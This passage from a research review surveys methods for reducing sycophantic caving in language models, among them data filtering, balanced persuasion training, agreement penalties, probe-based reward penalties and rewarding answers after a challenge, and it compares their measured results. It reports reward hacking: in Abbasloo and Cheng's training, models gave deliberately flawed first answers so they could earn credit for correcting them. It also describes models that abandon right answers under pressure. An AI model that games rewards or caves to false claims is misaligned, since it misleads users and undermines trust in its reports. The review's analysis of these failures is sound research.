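The first, probe-based data attribution, compares patterns of activity inside the network, called activations. The researchers measured how DPO had changed the model's activations on their exam questions, and which way each training pair pointed:

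behavior direction = average activations after DPO − average activations before DPO

pair direction = average activations on the chosen response − average activations on the rejected one

A pair whose direction is close to the behavior direction should push the model toward the new behavior. The researchers ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between the two directions and deleted the highest-ranked ones. Deleting as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect on caving, although the method's developers had removed 63 percent of a different unwanted behavior by deleting 30,000.

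The second method, logit-linear selection, starts from an instruction that produces the unwanted behavior. Blank and colleagues tried 12 instructions and picked one that included "When someone disputes your answer, you change it to match their suggestion." On questions the model had answered correctly, it raised the share of changed answers from 22.6 to 38.6 percent. (An instruction to be "extremely sycophantic" and always agree raised it by only 0.8 points.) For each response, they calculated how much the instruction changed its probability:

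shift = log P(response, with the instruction) − log P(response, without it).

A pair scores highly if the shift is larger for the chosen response than for the rejected one, after adjusting for length. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs should produce more caving than training on 25,000 random ones. Across 24 models trained with the method's usual settings, the difference was under 3 percentage points. With OLMo 3's own settings there was no difference, and deleting the highest-scoring pairs didn't reduce caving either.

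Both failures make sense if each pair contributes a little to the habit. Training on a random 75,000 of the pairs written by the two Qwen models produced a cave rate of 31 percent, about the same as training on the full dataset of roughly 260,000 pairs, so a developer could discard over 70 percent of the data and the model would still learn the habit.

The choice of which pairs to remove matters. Training only on the pairs GPT-4.1 had picked, which meant discarding all the Qwen pairs, gave a cave rate of 21 percent. Knowing which model wrote a response was more useful than anything the two methods found in the responses. Filtering may still work on other datasets. On Tulu 2.5, which doesn't rely on pairing a strong writer with a weak one, logit-linear selection found pairs that made a model more sycophantic.

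### Reversing labels

Reversing the labels can work when the fault is easy to see. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred responses that complied with toxic requests. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the pairs that differed most in this respect, then trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would give 25 percent). Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

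Concessions are harder to relabel, because "The capital is Sydney" is a mistake in one conversation and a correction in another. Even perfect labels might not be enough. In the invented dataset of 1,000 disputes used earlier to illustrate an audit, the user is right 800 times. Raters choose the concession in 85 percent of those disputes and in 40 percent of the rest. Suppose again that a reward model can recognize a concession but can't tell who is right, so it learns one score gap for all disputes:

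| Change to the data | Concession labeled as chosen | Score gap in favor of conceding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | +1.15 |
| Correct every mistaken label | 80% | +1.39 |
| Give right and wrong users equal weight | 62.5% | +0.51 |
| Both | 50% | 0 |

Correcting the labels makes this reward model favor concessions *more*, because users in these data are usually right, so the correct label usually favors conceding. Giving equal weight to cases where the user is right and cases where the user is wrong helps, but removing the raters' own bias also requires correcting the labels.

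Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose this kind of balancing. They suggest checking a dataset by the validity and subject of users' claims and by how open users are to disagreement, then reweighting it before training. They did not train a model on rebalanced data. Their results suggest that developers should also check how much is at stake in each conversation. In Chatbot Arena, the margin for the more agreeable response was 7.8 percent in low-stakes conversations and 16.3 percent in high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 percent to 2.9 percent.

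Balancing the data could also have a downside. If users are right in 80 percent of disputes, an assistant that can't check a claim does better by conceding than by holding its position. Training it on balanced data would help it keep its right answers, but could also make it reject valid corrections on the subjects it knows least about.

### Adding pairs that penalize flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models for five traits, including sycophancy, and then added edited pairs to the models' training data. They found pairs in which neither response showed a given trait and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to show it, for example by adding flattery. The original chosen response stayed the winner. They mixed in some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

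Across the five traits, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench, an earlier version of the same benchmark, barely changed. The method worked well for vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points, but for sycophancy disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increase to overcorrection. The reward models already chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, and the new pairs pushed them further in that direction. A developer should therefore measure a reward model's bias before trying to correct it. But with only 100 test pairs for each trait, the increase is about four pairs and could be due to chance. The new pairs also contained no challenges, so a reward model could learn to penalize praise without learning when to concede.

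### Making the user's opinion irrelevant

Another approach is to add examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, after testing Google's PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The models would endorse a false sum if the user did, even though they rejected it when the user gave no opinion.

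Wei and colleagues built their examples from public language-processing tasks. For instance, a user might say that a film review is positive and ask the model to classify it, and the correct answer would depend only on the review. Each example gives the model an answer to imitate, without a rejected alternative, but preference pairs could use the same design.

Wang (2024) later found, in *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures*, that synthetic data made GPT-4o more accurate and less sycophantic. The test used only 100 true-or-false questions, so a measured rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

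Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to fix ten problems, including sycophancy. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained Qwen3.5-2B on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on the work of Wei and colleagues.

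On each benchmark, the agents' score was

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

and they tried to raise the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. In repeat runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23 percent of the gap to a perfect score in one comparison and 29 percent in another. The best method for deception closed 82 percent, though on a different model and different benchmarks.

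Chen and colleagues also used a test that the agents never saw, in which a user keeps pressing a false premise over several turns. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on it, so the training carried over to this kind of challenge. But because the user is always wrong, a model that never conceded anything would get a perfect score. The checks for side effects covered exam questions, arithmetic and following instructions, none of which would reveal stubbornness. Instruction-following scores fell with the reported methods for all ten problems, but a method would usually pass the checks unless its score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points.

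One of the agents' recipes could make the model stubborn. The model answers a question, and a template replies, "Are you sure? I think it is ...". The model then writes one reply that keeps its answer and one that concedes, and DPO always treats the first as better. The published summary includes no step to check whether the original answer was right, and a model with two billion parameters will often be wrong.

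In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only its training data. About 2,400 examples brought its combined score on the ten problems to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that a small amount of well-chosen data can improve a model considerably, but the combined score doesn't show how much sycophancy improved.

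### Teaching a model when to concede

If the user is wrong in every added dispute, "never concede" fits the data as well as "concede only when the user is right", and it is easier to learn. Including disputes in which the user is right distinguishes the two rules, because if the user is right in half the disputes, a model that never concedes is wrong half the time.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared one-sided and balanced training directly. They had two small models debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several replies under different instructions, such as to appeal to logic, to resist or to be accepting, so the debate branched into a tree. Each reply received the score

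1 if its answer was correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of the replies directly after it.

The last term adds up credit along each branch, so a reply could also score well by leading the debate toward the right answer. When two replies to the same message gave different answers, the researchers made them a preference pair and labeled the higher-scoring one as chosen. The labels therefore depended on correct answers rather than on which reply someone liked more.

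They trained some models only on pairs in which resisting was right, some only on pairs in which accepting was right, and some on equal numbers of both. Resisting was more common in the debates, so they discarded some of the resisting pairs to balance the set. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen replies, then trained on the pairs with DPO.

The test used new debates in which half of the models' answers were right and half were wrong. The cave rates below count every failure to keep a right answer, including refusals to answer.

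| Model | Training pairs | Cave rate | Correction rate | Correction rate minus cave rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 74.7% | 65.6% | −9.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Resisting only | 35.3% | 22.4% | −12.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Balanced | 47.0% | 59.2% | +12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 72.9% | 59.2% | −13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Resisting only | 45.3% | 19.4% | −25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Balanced | 38.3% | 60.2% | +21.9 |
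| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 45.5% | 61.5% | +16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Resisting only | 49.3% | 13.7% | −35.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balanced | 19.6% | 68.7% | +49.1 |

Training Mistral only to resist halved its cave rate but cut its correction rate by about two-thirds. The last column shows that it became no better at telling right proposals from wrong ones. Balanced training lowered the cave rate in all three models and reduced corrections slightly in only one. (The 70B model trained only to resist is an unusual case, because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer at all.)

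A test that measured only resistance to misinformation would have favored the model trained only to resist. When an opponent argued for misinformation, the 70B model without either training adopted it 61 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the balanced version and 15 percent for the version trained only to resist.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also asked the models 1,000 trivia questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 40.1 percent. The balanced version scored 73.2 percent before the challenge and 73.4 percent after it, so it became more resistant without losing accuracy. Some of its answers may still have changed, since right answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became right can cancel out.

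The researchers then predicted with 96 percent accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the proposed one. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. A model like this should be hard to pressure into switching, but the corrections it accepts will mostly be ones it already finds plausible. It could accept that the capital of Australia is Canberra and still reject a correct but unfamiliar date.

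The agents in Chen and colleagues' study developed a similar design to address deception. Their best method put false and true statements in identical contexts and trained the model to correct the false ones and affirm the true ones. A human researcher's proposal for the same problem also included cases where the pressure favored the truth, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict users by reflex.

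Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured correction rates only in trivia debates between AI models. Their other tests included misinformation and commonsense reasoning, but every question had a definite answer, and apologies didn't affect the scores. In one example, the model trained only to accept persuasion apologizes and adopts a wrong date for Rolls-Royce's purchase of Bentley. In another, the balanced model says "I was mistaken" and accepts a correct World Cup scorer. Training on correct answers can therefore change when a model concedes without teaching it when an apology is deserved.

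### Choosing different raters

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and sampling more diverse responses. They base this on Community Alignment's near-zero margin for agreement, but that dataset differed from the others in more than its raters. Having the same people rate pairs from all three datasets would help show whether the raters caused the difference.

Another idea is to have someone other than the person who wrote the prompt judge the replies, though none of the studies discussed here tests this. Other raters would have less reason to defend the user's claim, but they might share the user's mistake, as Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes seemed to. Those crowdworkers couldn't look anything up, so giving raters a reliable source might help more than replacing them.

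### Matching the writers

Blank and colleagues recommend that the models writing the chosen and rejected responses be about equally sycophantic. Their runs suggest that matching the models' sizes may matter more. These are the results for all Qwen3 pairings in which the larger model wrote the chosen responses. Before DPO, the trained model's cave rate was 12.5 percent.

| Chosen writer (cave rate) | Rejected writer (cave rate) | Size ratio | Trained model's cave rate |
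|---|---|---|---|
| 32B (13.6%) | 14B (5.3%) | 2.3 | 15.8% |
| 14B (5.3%) | 4B (6.7%) | 3.5 | 24.5% |
| 4B (6.7%) | 0.6B (0.6%) | 6.7 | 28.0% |
| 32B (13.6%) | 4B (6.7%) | 8 | 29.8% |
| 14B (5.3%) | 0.6B (0.6%) | 23 | 36.5% |
| 32B (13.6%) | 0.6B (0.6%) | 53 | 38.1% |

The trained model's cave rate rises with every increase in the size ratio. Even the two writers with the closest cave rates, 14B and 4B, nearly doubled the trained model's rate. But these are only six runs from one family of models, and the OLMo 2 runs did not follow this pattern.

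Using writers of similar size could also weaken the training, since the method depends on one writer being better than the other. Exam accuracy was 56.3 percent before DPO. After DPO, it was 56.7 percent when the two writers were closest in size and 57.7 percent when they were furthest apart. The difference is small, but exam questions don't measure most of what preference training is meant to improve.

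As a practical alternative, Blank and colleagues suggest using an AI judge to choose responses from a large pool of models. Caving fell during DPO in Tülu 3, which used this approach, but rose in OLMo 3 even when they trained it only on the pairs chosen by an AI judge. A large pool therefore seems to reduce the risk of caving but not remove it.

### Are comparisons themselves the problem?

Cheng (2026), who is not the Cheng who led *ELEPHANT*, writes in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that "No amount of preference data can eliminate this problem." Cheng argues that a rater asked which response is better has to combine accuracy, tone, detail and much else into a single choice. Agreement with the user tends to accompany perceived quality, so a model learns to treat it as a sign of quality, and more comparisons only reinforce this. Cheng would instead ask raters what is *wrong* with a response,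 because they can check factual errors and contradictions one at a time. The paper presents no experiments.

Community Alignment is evidence against the claim that comparing responses inevitably rewards agreement. Its annotators also compared responses, yet the overall margin for agreement was only +1.5 percent, and it was negative for several kinds of doubtful claim. The evidence is limited because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these data, and the annotators still leaned somewhat toward agreement in the pairs that tested it most directly.

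Balanced persuasion training is a better counterexample because it used preference pairs to reduce caving while largely preserving corrections. But its labels came from an answer key, which makes them close to the checkable-error labels Cheng favors. The important difference seems to be what a label records, not whether it compares two responses.

The OLMo 3 results support Cheng's pessimism, but for a different reason. The model caved more after training even though its labels did not favor agreement. Dropping comparisons does not avoid the problem either. Cheng cites KTO, which labels single responses as desirable or undesirable, as a success for learning from negative feedback. But when Blank and colleagues used KTO on OLMo 3's data, the cave rate rose to 34 percent, slightly higher than with DPO.

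Asking raters to mark errors could still improve the data on disputes, because abandoning a right answer and defending a wrong one would both count as errors. Raters could also mark "I apologize for my mistake" as false when there was no mistake. They couldn't mark "I'm sorry for the confusion" as false for that reason, because it doesn't claim there was a mistake, and Cheng accepts that models may still have to learn tone from preferences.

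## Does changing the reward work, and what does it cost?

A developer can also leave the preference data alone and change the reward used in training. The simplest change is to penalize any response that endorses a user's false claim. Other methods detect signs of sycophancy inside a model, reward the answer an assistant gives after a challenge, or add penalties as bad habits appear. Where researchers have measured both unwarranted concessions and valid corrections, the two have mostly fallen together.

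### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ (lambda) from the score whenever the user's claim is false and the response endorses it:

corrected score = score − λ × A,

where A is again 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. When the user is right, the score stays the same. They derive the smallest λ that stops training from raising agreement above its starting level:

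λ = (1/β) × log( average exp(β × score) of agreeing responses / average exp(β × score) of correcting responses ),

or zero if this comes out negative. Both averages are over the starting model's responses, and β is the optimization strength.

In the earlier example, where raters chose the agreeing response 55 percent of the time, every agreeing response scored 0.20 higher than every correcting one. The ratio is exp(0.20 × β), so λ is 0.20 for any β. Subtracting 0.20 from the score of each agreeing response makes the two kinds score the same, so the model agrees 30 percent of the time, as it did before training. Without the subtraction, it would agree 76 percent of the time at a β of 10.

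The penalty does not reduce the starting model's 30 percent agreement rate. Its advantage is that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, it produces the one closest in KL divergence to the model ordinary training would have produced. It also leaves the relative probabilities of the agreeing responses as ordinary training would have set them, which can be a drawback. In the earlier example, where one agreeing response in 100 was persuasive enough to score 5, a β of 2 requires a λ of about 1.7 to bring agreement back to 30 percent. But more than 99 percent of the agreeing responses are then the persuasive kind.

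Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single λ that keeps agreement from rising on average. Agreement can still change a lot on individual prompts. Suppose agreement scores 0.40 higher than correction on half the prompts and the same on the rest, the model initially agrees 30 percent of the time on both halves, and β is 5. A shared λ of about 0.24 keeps the average at 30 percent, but agreement rises to 49 percent on the first half and falls to 11 percent on the second.

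The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues suggest detecting agreement with an AI judge or a small trained classifier, but warn that users often only imply their views and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. They prove that the penalty works in theory but do not train a model with it. They also leave open whether a real model would keep the other benefits of preference training.

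What if a developer can detect concessions but can't tell who is right? The earlier formula for auditing reward models, in which conceding adds *g* points and a true claim adds *t*, gives a partial answer. With a penalty λ on every concession, the conceding reply leads by

*g* − *t* − λ when the first answer was right, and *g* + *t* − λ when it was wrong.

Setting λ equal to *g* cancels the bias toward conceding, and the reward model then ranks the replies correctly in both conversations if *t* is positive. A blanket penalty can therefore remove a bias without labels showing who is right, but it can't add knowledge the reward model lacks. If λ is larger than *g* + *t*, the reward model scores holding above conceding even when the user is right. Since *g* and *t* probably vary between conversations, any single λ will be too large for some of them.

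*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) instead splits sycophancy into two failures and gives each its own term in the reward. Each question comes with two contexts containing evidence for opposite answers, and a user may add a claim of authority. The model should give the same answer with or without that claim, but change its answer when the evidence changes. This is close to judging a concession by the evidence available at the time. Requiring the same answer after a bare "Are you sure?" would be too strict, because *Room to Reconsider* found that such a challenge can lead a model to fix its mistakes.

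### Looking for sycophancy inside the model

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophantic responses from a reward model's internal activations rather than from the text itself. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the reward model's score.

They used about 400 labeled examples. In one set, any agreement with the user's opinion counted as sycophantic, and a probe trained only on that set penalized all agreement, which would include agreeing that the earth is round. So they added questions about film reviews, where agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong.

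A language model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, which the user had said they either liked or disliked, and a reward model picked the comment it scored highest. With the original scores from the reward model UltraRM, choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, but with the penalty it made the feedback depend less on it. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, choosing from more comments reduced this dependence even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

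Feedback on a poem has no correct answer and doesn't require the model to reconsider an earlier one, so the experiment gives neither a cave rate nor a correction rate. Some of the probe's training examples were also comments on poems, and the non-sycophantic ones were neutral, so the penalty may have favored a neutral tone rather than an honest opinion. Papadatos and Freedman did not check whether the penalty made the comments worse in other respects.

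Fel and colleagues later tested penalties of this kind during DPO. Neither penalizing individual answers nor filtering the data helped, perhaps because the model learns sycophancy from the data as a whole. Penalizing the model's reliance on a direction in its activations that represents sycophancy did keep sycophancy from rising, and it preserved the gains from DPO. This is encouraging for models like OLMo 3, whose preference pairs contain almost nothing to filter out. However, those gains don't show whether the model still accepts valid corrections.

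Fein and colleagues tried a more drastic approach, which was to remove agreement from the reward model's activations altogether. They averaged the activations for replies that accepted a user's suggested answer, subtracted the average for replies that gave another answer, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction *p*. They then replaced each activation *h* with

*h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*,

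which deletes the part of *h* that lies along *p*. The reward model needs no retraining. These are some of the results when the user suggests an answer:

| Reward model | Questions | Cave rate, before → after | Correction rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | GSM8K | 59.6% → 42.2% | 69.1% → 24.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | GSM8K | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
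| Skywork Qwen 8B | MMLU | 21.9% → 19.4% | 45.2% → 38.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | BIG-bench | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

Across five reward models and four collections of questions, the cave rate fell in 17 of 20 cases, but the correction rate fell in 18, each time by more percentage points than the cave rate did. AllenAI's model did worst on mathematics, where it ended up favoring more mistaken suggestions and far fewer correct ones.

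Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful information in the activations, so removing agreement also damages that information. The same technique worked well on hedging. The reward models had penalized correct answers that opened with an expression of doubt, but afterward that penalty was under 2 percentage points for every model and slightly negative for two. General quality on RewardBench 2 also held up after they removed the directions for hedging, length and position, but they did not report RewardBench 2 results for the agreement direction.

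### Rewarding the answer after a challenge

Training with an answer key requires no detector, because a program can check the final answer. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models this way in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, without preference data or a reward model.

In each training example, the model first answers a question. Then, in a separate conversation, the same model argues against that answer as strongly as it can, whether or not the answer was right, and without seeing the answer key. Finally, it returns to the first conversation, judges whether the objection's answer is correct, and gives a final answer. Training rewards the first answer, the judgment and the final answer, but not the objection, so the model has no incentive to write weak objections.

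The reward adds 1 point for a right first answer, 0.4 for a right ruling and 1 for a right final answer, which doubles to 2 if the first answer and the objection were both wrong. It subtracts 0.5 for abandoning a right answer and 0.5 for staying wrong after a correct objection. If the ruling matches the final choice, the totals are:

| Situation | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
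| First answer right, objection wrong | 2.4 (holds) | 0.5 (concedes) |
| First answer wrong, objection right | 1.4 (concedes) | −0.5 (holds) |
| Both wrong | 2.4 (finds a new answer) | 0.4 (keeps the first answer) |

Caving and stubbornness each lower the reward by 1.9 points, so the reward itself favors neither. To find out which part mattered, Abbasloo and Cheng trained other versions of Qwen3-8B on the same questions. They then had each version argue against its own answers to 327 new questions.

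| Version | Abandoned a right answer (share of all questions) | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.3% | 62.8% |
| Rewarded for a single answer, no objection | 13.9% | 61.7% |
| Rewarded for reviewing its own answer, no objection | 15.0% | 60.7% |
| SCoRe, an earlier self-correction method | 12.2% | 64.9% |
| Sees objections, rewarded only for the first answer | 14.0% | 61.8% |
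| Must give a ruling, but earns nothing for it | 2.9% | 70.5% |
| Full method | 1.0% | 73.5% |

Caving fell only in the versions that were rewarded for the answer they gave after an objection. The original model caved on 10.3 percent of all questions, and the trained model on 1.0 percent. Since about two-thirds of the original model's first answers were right, it caved on roughly 15 percent of the questions it had first answered correctly, compared with under 2 percent for the trained model.

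Training for accuracy alone doesn't seem to reduce caving. Over one run of the single-answer version, the share of first answers that were right rose from 67.6 to 71.4 percent, but the share of right answers the model gave up when challenged also rose, from 31.8 to 38.9 percent. This may help explain why OLMo 3's last training stage, which also rewarded checkable answers, did not reduce its caving.

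The models' own objections turned out to be fairly easy to resist. Abbasloo and Cheng also used objections from 17 models, some much stronger, and gave every version the same first answers and objections. These are the cave and correction rates, with d′ and bias calculated from them:

| Model | Cave rate | Correction rate | d′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 46.6% | 84.0% | 1.08 | −0.45 |
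| Qwen3-8B, full method | 10.6% | 58.3% | 1.46 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, larger penalty for stubbornness | 15.9% | 64.8% | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 9B before training | 75.2% | 93.2% | 0.81 | −1.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, full method | 10.6% | 63.0% | 1.58 | 0.46 |

Both models became better at telling right objections from wrong ones, but they also went from conceding too readily to conceding too reluctantly. Qwen now rejects about four in ten valid corrections, up from one in six. Only about 40 percent of the objections it saw in training reached the right answer, which may be part of the reason. Increasing the penalty for stubbornness from 0.5 to 2 restored some acceptance of valid corrections but also led to more caving.

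The method's net effect depends on how often users are right. With the method, Qwen caves 36 percentage points less often in disputes where it is right, but it also corrects itself about 26 points less often in disputes where the user is right. Overall accuracy therefore improves unless users are right in more than about 58 percent of disputes. If users were right 80 percent of the time, as in the invented dataset used earlier, the training would lower overall accuracy.

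Instructions alone had much less effect. Telling the original Qwen model to keep its answer unless the objection proved it wrong "beyond doubt" lowered its cave rate only from 46.6 to 40.5 percent. Basta and colleagues got much better results by instructing Llama 3.3 70B, so the effect of instructions may depend on the model and the kind of challenge.

Rewarding corrections also creates an exploit: a model can give a flawed first answer on purpose and then fix it. Abbasloo and Cheng observed this while developing their method. Their final version removes most of the incentive by giving a full point for a right first answer. According to the table of rewards, a model that starts with a flawed answer can then get at most 2.4 points, the same as one that starts with a right answer. If a right first answer earned only half a point, a model that kept it would get 1.9 points, while one that started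 with a flawed answer could still get 2.4.

As a control, Abbasloo and Cheng compared first answers before and after training. Across nine public benchmarks, accuracy rose from 53.3 to 55.6 percent for Qwen and from 27.0 to 36.9 percent for Gemma, so training did not make first answers less accurate. They also checked whether models were just copying the objection's answer. The version rewarded only for its first answer copied it 69 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for the versions rewarded for their rulings. They acknowledge that a model that wrongly rejects valid objections would pass all these checks.

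The objection's content matters. Replacing it in training with a fixed passage that criticized the answer without naming a mistake reduced the model's gain to between a third and a half of its original size. That passage resembles a user who says "That's wrong" without giving a reason. Because it proposed no answer, training always treated it as wrong, so the model could learn simply to ignore it.

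Abbasloo and Cheng also tested the Llama 3.1 8B model that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues released after their balanced persuasion training. When given worked objections to its answers on reasoning problems, it caved 15 points less often than the original Llama, but it also accepted corrections about 15 points less often. The same training had improved both rates on trivia debates, so the skill may not carry over from recalling facts to judging an argument. The two methods used different training data, so the comparison doesn't show which is better in general.

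This approach is limited mainly by its need for questions with checkable answers. In addition, AI models wrote the objections, and the test prompt included an instruction to assess each objection before answering, which ordinary users rarely give. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain when an annoyed user just writes "No, it's Sydney."

### Penalties that change during training

All of these methods target a fault that the developer already knows about. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model look for new faults while training was under way. Every five steps it read 32 responses with their scores and could write one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. A second model checked every response against the current list:

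new score = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

A penalty was removed from the list when no response in a sample triggered it. The researchers tested this method on counseling, with a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences, and on short stories. When they used the reward model alone, its scores kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Adding the penalties raised the final counseling score from 3.37 to 3.80 and the final story score from 54.8 to 60.5.

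Baldo and colleagues don't name sycophancy among the habits they discuss. Their examples include counseling replies that open with "Okay", whose share grew from almost none to about 60 percent without penalties, and stories that nearly all contained the word "galactic". Retraining the reward model on the habits they had found did not stop such habits.

This approach suits habits that are visible in a single response and harmless until they become common, such as opening with "I apologize for the confusion." Unwarranted concessions are harder to handle this way, because the judge would need to know who was right.

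### Comparing the methods

The figures for removing a direction are for Skywork Qwen 0.6B on mathematics, and those for rewarding the later answer are for Qwen3-8B. The settings differ too much to rank the methods by these rates. A blank cell means there is no measurement to compare.

| Method | Information needed | Tested on | Cave rate | Correction rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
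| Agreement penalty (Shapira and colleagues) | Agreement detector, and who is right | Theory only | | | |
| Probe score subtracted from reward (Papadatos and Freedman) | Labeled examples, access to the reward model | Feedback on poems | | | |
| Penalty on relying on a sycophancy direction (Fel and colleagues) | Direction in the model's activations | DPO training | Sycophancy did not rise | | Gains from DPO kept |
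| Removing an agreement direction (Fein and colleagues) | Pairs of agreeing and disagreeing replies | Answers suggested by a user | 60% → 42% | 69% → 25% | |
| Rewarding the answer after a challenge (Abbasloo and Cheng) | Answer key | Objections from 17 models | 47% → 11% | 84% → 58% | First answers slightly more accurate |
| Evolving penalties (Baldo and colleagues) | AI models to write and apply penalties | Counseling and stories | | | Better on outside benchmarks |

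None of these methods treats apologies separately from concessions. With an answer key, "I'm sorry for my mistake. The capital is Canberra" gets the same reward as "The capital is Canberra", so training could leave a habit of apologizing for nonexistent mistakes unchanged. An agreement detector could instead penalize any reply that sounds apologetic. Since assistants often apologize while keeping their claim, such a detector would often penalize them for politely holding their position.

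Apologies may be easier to change than concessions. "I'm sorry for the confusion" is a set phrase that can be added to a reply without changing its claim, like the hedging phrase that Fein and colleagues dealt with successfully. Removing a direction for apologies might therefore work, even though removing one for agreement failed. Shapira and colleagues' formula also applies to any trait, so a developer could give unneeded apologies their own λ, separate from the λ for unwarranted concessions. Nobody seems to have tried either approach.
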